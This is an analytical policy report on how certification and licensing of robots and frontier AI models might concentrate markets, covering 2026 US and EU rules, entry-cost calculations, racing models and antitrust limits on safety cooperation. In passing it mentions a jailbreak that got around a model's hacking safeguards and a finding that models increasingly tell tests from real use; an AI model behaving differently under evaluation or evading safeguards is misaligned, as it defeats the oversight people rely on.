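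If a supplier offered its model with test evidence that certifiers accepted, small robot makers could reuse that evidence, much as small car makers reuse their headlamp suppliers' approvals. More firms could then afford to make robots, but they would have good reason to choose the same few models, just as websites chose large vendors after the GDPR. Certification could therefore make the market for robots less concentrated while making the market for the models inside them more concentrated.

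## Frontier AI models

The general AI models inside many robots come from a small group of developers. Neither the EU nor the United States has passed a law requiring those developers to get approval before releasing a model. In June 2026, however, the US government caused two frontier models to go offline and delayed the general release of a third. American developers now face something close to certification, but they have no published standard to meet.

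### Which rules already apply

Most of the laws define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Most of the thresholds below come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Measure | Closest form of rule | Who it covers | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
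| EU AI Act, basic duties | Disclosure | Models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP | No |
| EU AI Act, extra duties | Self-certification | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the EU's AI Office designates | No |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue of at least $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosure | As in California | No |
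| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Disclosure, plus an audit | Large frontier developers | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government testing | Models that the National Security Agency (NSA) selects | Not on paper |
| Commerce Department action, June 2026 | Certification, in effect | Two Anthropic models | Yes, for foreign users |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary audit | Six companies | No |

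The EU requires developers to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the largest models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can do the evaluation themselves, so this is a form of self-certification, although the European Commission can order a model off the market afterwards. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also commit to outside evaluation, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

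The three state laws require developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Legislators in New York and California included outside evaluation in drafts of their laws but later removed it.

CSIS found that the state bills that became law require what leading developers already do, while the strictest bills failed. Such laws add little to an incumbent's costs. They would add more to a newcomer's, but the American laws exempt developers from most of the duties until their revenue reaches $500 million. The compliance costs therefore fall mostly on large firms, the opposite of what critics fear. The EU has no revenue test, so even a start-up with no sales takes on the heavier duties as soon as it trains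 a model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Compute thresholds are also hard for outsiders to check. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google were probably missing from the list because developers publish so little about their training. A regulator would therefore depend on developers to report that the law applies to them.

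The largest companies signed the White House accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

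### A voluntary system that restricted three models

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary testing programme. The director of the NSA decides which models the programme covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers can then give government agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

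Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow but disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

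The department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then made security commitments, which The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes as the condition for lifting the restriction.

Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and had to wait until 8 July for clearance to launch more widely. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

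The legal basis for these measures is weak. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory approval system by executive order without authority from a statute. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for its directive on Anthropic's models, according to HEAL Security. That law concerns exports, which is why the directive mentioned only foreigners. OpenAI delayed in response to a request, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

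The process that the Center for American Progress calls licensing looks more like certification, because its decisions concern individual models. But applicants for ordinary certification can read the requirements. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and did not publish it, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has been allowed to see it.

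Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, objected mainly to this uncertainty. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

As in the free-entry model, uncertainty about approval can deter entrants even if the certifier charges nothing. A developer with staff in Washington can at least ask officials what they want. Discretion also lets a government treat rivals differently. Anthropic's best models, for example, were unavailable for over two weeks while its competitors kept selling theirs. However, both companies affected so far have been market leaders, and there is no public example of the system keeping out a start-up.

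Congress could replace this arrangement with clearer rules. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require companies to submit frontier models for government testing but would let them release the models whatever the tests found, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains.

### Three leaders and many followers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the market. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also make advanced models. A market of three equal firms would have an HHI of 3,333. If those three firms instead split 80 percent of the market equally and ten smaller firms had 2 percent each, the HHI would be about 2,170. Both figures are above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration, but buyers in the second market would have many more alternatives.

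Economists disagree about whether the number of leaders will shrink further. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. AI resembles one because training a model is expensive but using it to answer another question is cheap. If training costs $1 billion, two firms that split the customers spend $1 billion more on training than one firm would. A large user base could add to a single firm's advantage by supplying data for its next model. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk for the research organisation RAND, assesses these conditions. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have called for early government action against monopoly.

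Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the earlier studies predate two important changes. The first, they argue, is that although training the world's best model is enormously expensive, training an equally good one six months later is now cheap. Their main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a follower that spends far less ends up only slightly behind. Better training methods then reduce the cost of catching up.

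The second change is the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Developers now compete more to build good practice environments than to collect users' data, so a large user base matters less. Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful, because the prospect of temporary profits gives firms a reason to innovate.

The argument about followers is persuasive when applied to most customers, who do not need the very best model. It is weaker at the frontier, where the leader can still charge more for six months at a time. Practice environments are also a fixed cost, so the second change removes one advantage of size but may strengthen another.

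Falling training costs alone may not explain why followers spend so little. By one often-cited figure, training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Costs therefore halved about every 15 months, and at that rate matching a $1 billion model after six months would still cost over $750 million. Training costs have fallen faster for language models, but followers probably also save money by avoiding the leaders' failed experiments and by distillation, or training on the output of a better model. Anthropic wants developers to report unauthorised distillation to the government and to each other. If such measures worked, they would protect the leaders' investment and make it more expensive to follow them.

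### The cost of a check beside the cost of a model

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Reported costs are much lower for developers following behind the frontier. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that DeepSeek's R1 model cost $294,000 to train, but that covers only the last stage of training, which started from an existing model. CSIS cites a reported cost of $6 million for R1 and adds that the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. An entrant also has to pay for failed experiments, so these figures understate the cost of joining the market.

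The following figures are illustrations. They assume that a safety requirement costs $10 million per model and apply the entry formula to developers of three sizes:

| Fixed cost before the requirement | Increase | Fall in n + 1 | Requirement that would lower n + 1 by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.5% | $235 million |
| $100 million | 10% | 4.7% | $23 million |
| $20 million | 50% | 18% | $4.7 million |

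Ten million dollars would pay 20 specialists $500,000 each for a year. The nearest official cost estimates are for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act, and they came to about €700,000 over five years for a small robot maker without a quality system. The duties for those systems differ from those for frontier models, but even ten times that amount would be only about €7 million.

The critics' third premise therefore looks wrong for companies that compete at the frontier. Because of the rounding effect described earlier, a $10 million requirement could still make the market unprofitable for a third or fourth developer that was barely breaking even, but so could almost any other expense.

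The premise is more plausible for developers behind the leaders, though whether they have to pay depends on how the threshold is set. A rule that covers only the most capable models of the day would usually exempt a developer six months behind. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of hacking ability would apply to the same developer once its model reached that level, and the $10 million would be a much larger share of its budget than of a leader's. The second kind of rule makes more sense for safety, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous after a better model appears.

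### The price of a month's delay

The delay from certification may hurt a frontier developer more than the expense of the check itself. If cheaper rivals match a model after about six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of the model's commercial life. In the entry formula, losing a sixth of the market lowers n + 1 by 8.7 percent, as much as a 20 percent rise in fixed costs would. For a developer with fixed costs of $1 billion, the delay therefore has the same effect on entry as a certificate costing $200 million.

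| Delay | Share of a 180-day commercial life | Fall in n + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days (GPT-5.6's limited release) | 7% | 3.4% |
| 18 days (restriction on Fable 5) | 10% | 5.1% |
| 30 days (review period in the executive order) | 17% | 8.7% |
| 90 days (review period first proposed) | 50% | 29% |

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* gives the 90-day figure. It also points out that public release usually follows a period of partner testing, so the wait can exceed 30 days.

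These losses assume that the developer's rivals do not have to wait. If every developer waits 30 days, each model and its replacement both launch 30 days late, so the model still sells for 180 days. The remaining cost is mostly interest. At the rates used earlier, 30 days' interest on $1 billion costs an established company $6.6 million and a start-up $25 million. A review can also overlap with testing the developer would have done anyway.

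A uniform delay does little to concentrate the market, but a delay that affects only some firms can harm them greatly. For example, American reviews do not bind Chinese developers. Anthropic could also keep selling its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable was offline, whereas a start-up with a single model would have had nothing else to sell.

### The case for licensing and the case against

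*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for stricter control. It identifies three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and a model's abilities can spread quickly to people who misuse them. It proposes safety standards, registration of frontier developers, and a regulator with the power to enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to release or even to develop a model. The rules would apply only to frontier models.

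Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write the paper, which gave critics a reason to be suspicious. But another co-author, the economist Anton Korinek, has also written with Jai Vipra about the danger that AI will concentrate in a few firms, which shows that someone can worry about concentration and still favour strict safety rules.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a licensing system would fail because bad actors could ignore it. To catch them, governments would have to watch every data centre, and the surveillance would have to grow as training became cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, could be trained for less than $1 million, using 384 chips for two months. They argued that licensing would gain a few years at most, and would meanwhile leave a handful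 of companies in control and thousands of applications dependent on the same models, with the same security flaws.

Two of these claims are in tension, because licensing cannot keep many competitors out if anyone can train a powerful model and licences are impossible to enforce. Both can hold only if licensing restrains law-abiding firms but no one else. This is plausible, since a bank or hospital would probably refuse an unlicensed model while a criminal would not. Licensing would then increase concentration but add little safety.

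Later events partly support both sides. Models that followed the frontier did become cheap, as Kapoor and Narayanan expected, but the most capable models became much more expensive. The government got two of these taken offline within days because a single company ran them. Enforcement is easier against the few firms at the frontier than against everyone who might later reach the same level.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed a third approach, which is to regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating models or their uses. A law that applied only above a certain level of spending would leave most entrants alone. It need not require companies to get permission before starting work, so it could avoid the main disadvantage of company licensing for newcomers. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to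 The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his later views come from inside one of the companies concerned.

### When the leaders ask for regulation

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a regulatory system modelled on aviation's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that binding rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody could say exactly how the risks would appear, and that publishing safety information was the right first step. He believes the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Mythos model has changed this, and now wants compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that would speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

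The detailed proposal, Anthropic (2026), would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A cost of $10 million a year would be less than 2 percent of revenue for a company covered by the revenue test, and less than 1 percent of research spending for one covered by the spending test. One option is to make the regulator go to court to block a model, which would limit the regulator's power to favour particular companies.

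OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's. The outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In this report's terms, OpenAI proposed an audit and Anthropic something much closer to certification.

In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further, urging a deliberate slowdown in development. Nine days later OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were also planning a standards body with Google. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, responded that such calls looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" labs set the rules. An analyst quoted by the Associated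 Press accused the leading companies of using safety to protect themselves from competition.

Anthropic replies that its proposals exempt small companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. Anthropic's head of state policy told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED countered that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so a handful of promising start-ups could reach the thresholds. They could, but a start-up with billions of dollars can also afford the tests.

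The large companies whose lobbying Singla studied tended to oppose exemptions for small firms. Anthropic is asking for such an exemption, which counts against the simplest version of the accusation. But the exemption would do Anthropic little harm if the rivals it worries about most are large enough to be covered by the rules.

The effects of a slowdown are also less obvious than its critics suggest. If the leading developers paused and their followers did not, the followers would catch up. The leaders would benefit if the slowdown also bound their followers, or if it let all of them spend less on racing each other. An agreement among the leaders to slow down would raise a separate antitrust question.

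Control over standards looks like a more reliable advantage. A company that helps write the tests can base them on methods it already uses, while an outsider has to adapt. This would not require bad faith, because the leading developers have the most experience testing frontier models. A standards body could reduce the advantage by giving smaller and open-weight developers votes and by publishing its tests. Those details will affect entrants more than the leaders' reasons for proposing the rules.

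### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

An open-weight developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that the developer then loses control. When officials objected to Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could switch the model off and later restore it. DeepSeek could not do this with copies of its models on other people's computers, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards.

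A certifier would therefore have to treat hosted and open-weight models differently. It could approve a hosted model together with its safeguards and withdraw approval if they failed. For an open-weight model, it would have to assume that someone would remove the safeguards, and it could not undo a mistake. A cautious certifier might refuse to let a developer publish the weights of a model that it would approve as a hosted service.

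Certification could concentrate the market far more by stopping open-weight releases than by adding testing costs. Open-weight developers supply much of the cheap competition that Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on. If certification stopped open releases above a certain level of ability, the leaders could charge high prices for that ability for longer than six months. A rule could have this effect without mentioning open weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A developer can easily shut down a hosted model but cannot shut down copies it does not control. None of the newer state bills in the CSIS comparison includes a shutdown requirement.

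Existing laws impose fewer duties on open-weight developers. A company that gives its models away may never earn $500 million, so it can remain exempt from the main duties in California and New York however capable its models become. The EU excuses open-source developers from some documentation unless their models fall under the heavier duties. These exemptions protect competition at some risk to safety, because a capable model can do just as much harm if its maker earns nothing from it.

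The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American certification rule could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad. Mills cites a finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any release in the year to June 2026. A strict American rule would therefore burden American open-weight developers most, while the leading developers of closed models would still face competition from China. Large American customers might avoid uncertified foreign models for fear of liability, just as many websites kept Google and dropped smaller vendors after the GDPR.

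The United States may also struggle to pass such a rule. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

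A certifier could compromise by letting a developer offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, once ordinary use had revealed its faults. But if the model started six months behind the frontier and the developer had to wait another six months for permission to release the weights, the model would be a year behind when people could download it. By then, the leading developers might have little reason to lower their prices.

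## Whether fewer firms means less competition on safety

Part of the critics' fourth premise is that firms with few rivals have less reason to compete on safety. Whether this is true depends on who can see a danger and who suffers from it.

The buyer of a warehouse robot can see how quickly it stops when someone steps in front of it, and may pay more for one that stops sooner. Competition should improve this kind of visible safety. But the buyer cannot see whether the maker tested the braking software against rare sensor faults. A maker that skips those tests can charge less and lose no sales until accidents reveal the difference, so competition may reward makers for neglecting safety that buyers cannot see. Competition also does little to protect third parties, such as pedestrians whom delivery robots might knock down.

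All of this applies to frontier AI. A business can check whether a chatbot insults its customers, but hidden faults are much harder to check for because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*. A model that helps someone build a weapon may also harm people who have never used AI.

### A race to build powerful AI

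Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which competition makes everyone less safe. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, x, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses its precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow the team down, so its progress is x − s.
3. The team with the most progress builds the AI. With probability s the AI is safe, and otherwise there is a disaster.
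4. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is none, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and each defeat it turns into a victory is worth es. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when es/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses

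s = μ / (ne)

or complete precautions if this exceeds 1. More teams therefore mean fewer precautions. The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), so that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

| Weight of skill (μ) | Teams | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
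| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Risk falls when skill matters more, because cutting precautions is then less likely to change who wins. Knowing how capable the teams are increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak can only hope to win by being reckless, and a leader that knows its lead is small has to cut precautions to keep it.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With five teams, no knowledge and μ = 1, halving e lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent. When enmity is very low, an extra team can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions. If e is 0.1 and each team knows only its own skill, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39 to 38 percent.

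In this model, if the cost of certification reduced the number of teams from five to two, the risk in the table's top rows would fall from 80 to 50 percent. If a certifier could instead make all five teams take precautions of at least 0.6, the risk would fall to 40 percent. Requiring precautions can therefore reduce risk more than reducing the number of firms, provided that the certifier can measure precautions and has authority over every team.

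The model probably exaggerates the benefits of concentration. In it, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution. A real monopolist could still save money by skimping on them. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, although followers now match the leading AI models within months. It also leaves out customers, who might reward a safer product.

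### Rivalry among firms that build on a model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which customers have more influence. One AI provider supplies several firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI as a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee, pays for any extra safety training it wants, and competes for customers.

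If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. Its cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, b is the penalty for a badly trained one, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. An agency that pays for extra training buys data until another piece costs more than it saves, which gives

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price of data and A is how strongly an agency's profit depends on its own costs.

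Competition makes the agencies invest more because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Taking those customers adds nothing to the profit of the industry as a whole. With five agencies, moderately similar services (a substitutability of 0.5) and β = 1, each agency's N is 53 percent higher than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

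But a market with fewer firms can be safer, as long as they still compete. In the same example, going from five agencies to two raises N by 21 percent, because each agency has more sales and so gains more from preventing accidents.

The provider has different incentives because its safety training benefits every agency. It invests more when it has more customers, and with enough of them it may do all the safety work itself. Tsoy finds that it may still invest less than would be best for the industry, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. As the number of agencies grows, total safety investment can first fall, because each agency is smaller, and then rise once the provider takes over the work.

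The two models lead to different conclusions because they cover different dangers. In Tsoy's model, an accident costs money to the firm whose chatbot caused it. In the racing model, a disaster harms everyone, and precautions make a team more likely to lose the race. A developer could have good reason to stop its chatbot from giving customers bad advice and still be tempted to shorten its tests for weapons risks. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and includes only one provider, so his results do not show whether competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes their AI systems safer.

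### Evidence from airlines and cars

Aircraft maintenance is an example of hidden safety because passengers cannot inspect it. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially the smaller airlines. If competition reduces profits, it may therefore reduce spending on safety that passengers cannot see. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, and the study does not directly measure the effect of having more rivals.

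The United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, which let in new airlines, but it kept the FAA's safety rules. Accident rates continued to fall, which suggests that an industry can become more competitive without becoming more dangerous if the safety rules stay in place. This does not show that competition made flying safer, because accident rates had already been falling for decades.

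Cars provide better evidence about visible safety. From 1979 NHTSA crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than in its compliance tests, and published the results. In Europe, the independent programme Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo earned them within months. The Rover 100 was an old design due for replacement anyway, but its one-star rating led Rover to stop making it sooner, by the end of the year.

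Safety ratings reward manufacturers only for the protection that is tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers redesigned their cars to do well on this test. When the institute later tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only one protected the passenger as well as the driver.

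Pedestrians benefited less than drivers. Euro NCAP also rated how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, but those scores stayed low for years while occupant protection improved. The EU made pedestrian protection compulsory for new types of car from 2005, and Euro NCAP made it part of a car's overall rating in 2009. Competition worked well for buyers' safety, but protecting other people took a rule or a single rating that covered both groups.

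### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Small firms may take the least care to avoid harming third parties. Shavell (1986) explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose an accident would do €50 million of damage, and a €100,000 precaution would lower its probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution prevents €250,000 of expected damage, so it is worth taking. A company with €100 million in assets would take it, because a court could make the company pay the whole €50 million. A start-up with €2 million can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only €10,000.

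Where liability is the only rule, replacing many small firms with a few large ones could improve safety. But liability may encourage small firms instead. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found that small firms became more common in hazardous American industries as liability grew, perhaps because large companies moved dangerous work into companies with little to lose.

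Certification reduces the problem whatever a firm's size, because a firm must take the precaution before it can sell anything. If a start-up can undercut its rivals only by leaving out a precaution that is worth its cost, its exit is not a loss to society. For the worst risks from frontier AI, though, even large firms may take too little care, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack could cost more than any company could pay.

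### A floor or a ceiling

Certification can remove the reward for exceeding the minimum standard. Suppose a maker could halve its robot's accidents for €2,000, and buyers would pay €3,000 more for such a robot if they could recognise it. If buyers can see only that every robot has passed, the maker cannot charge for the improvement and may build only to the standard. The compliance defence that Rogers studied in medical devices could have a similar effect, because makers gain less from preventing injuries when approval protects them from lawsuits. A firm may also hold back improvements for fear that the regulator will make them compulsory.

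On the other hand, a minimum standard stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones by skimping on safety that buyers can't see. In Ronnen's model of two firms, described earlier, the better firm also improved its product to stay ahead of the minimum. Car makers competed for stars in safety ratings even though the law already set crash standards. This suggests that a certifier can keep firms competing on safety by publishing detailed scores as well as a pass or fail.

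In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum below the level firms would choose anyway has no effect. A higher minimum raises safety until it becomes so strict that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak rule aimed mainly at the firms using a model can reduce safety, because the provider leaves more of the safety work to them. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper's simpler treatment of costs and to its leaving out competition between those firms.

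#### Promises by AI developers

AI developers' published safety policies show competition pushing both for and against safety. Anthropic's founders argued that competing on safety would lead rivals to improve in a "race to the top". Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, considers this idea hard to reconcile with the company's growth. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their own within a year. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Competition, or at least imitation, seems to have led more companies to make safety promises.

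Competition has been less successful at preserving safety commitments that could slow a developer down. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued.

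Both changes fit the racing model, in which a team's precautions depend on what its rivals do. The changes may also reflect experience, since companies wrote the early policies before they knew how to measure many of the risks. If competition is keeping companies from taking precautions, a certification rule would weaken that excuse, because every rival it covered would need the same safeguards to release a model.

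A law that enforces companies' own safety promises is more likely to limit how much they promise than a law that sets a common minimum. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for not following its own safety framework. A developer that promises more than its rivals takes on more legal risk, so it has a reason to promise less. Under a common minimum, a developer would gain nothing by promising less than the law requires.

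### Cooperation between rivals

Developers could also escape the race by agreeing on precautions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Lawfare suggests they may have feared scrutiny from competition regulators.

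American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

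An agreement to slow AI development could therefore be illegal even if it made the world safer. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

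#### The Senate bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, proposed in July by Senators Schiff and Banks (2026), would create an exemption allowing companies to share information and help each other against serious risks. These include weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

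A company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce these risks. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase them.

These safeguards have gaps. Companies must notify the department before a slowdown begins, but they do not need its approval or a reply. The department must keep the notice secret, so smaller rivals and customers might never learn of the agreement. The bill sets no limit on how long a slowdown can last. It states explicitly that the exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, but that statement covers only sharing information and assistance, not agreed slowdowns. A slowdown with such a purpose would still fail the good-faith test.

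The Just Security article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by two lawyers whose institute advised on the bill, argues for passing it. Official guidance would be quicker, but it would not protect companies from private lawsuits, as the September case illustrates. The government's existing procedures for reviewing proposed agreements often take months. In 2015, Congress passed a similar exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

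Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI companies doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These criticisms seem aimed at a broad exemption for slowdowns, and apply less to sharing information about a security flaw. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

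Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if regulators could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon have to consider many other social goals.

Even sincere cooperation could concentrate the market, for example by making it harder for followers to distil the leaders' models. With only a few leading developers, a single agreement could cover most frontier development, which makes both a safety pause and a cartel easier to organise.

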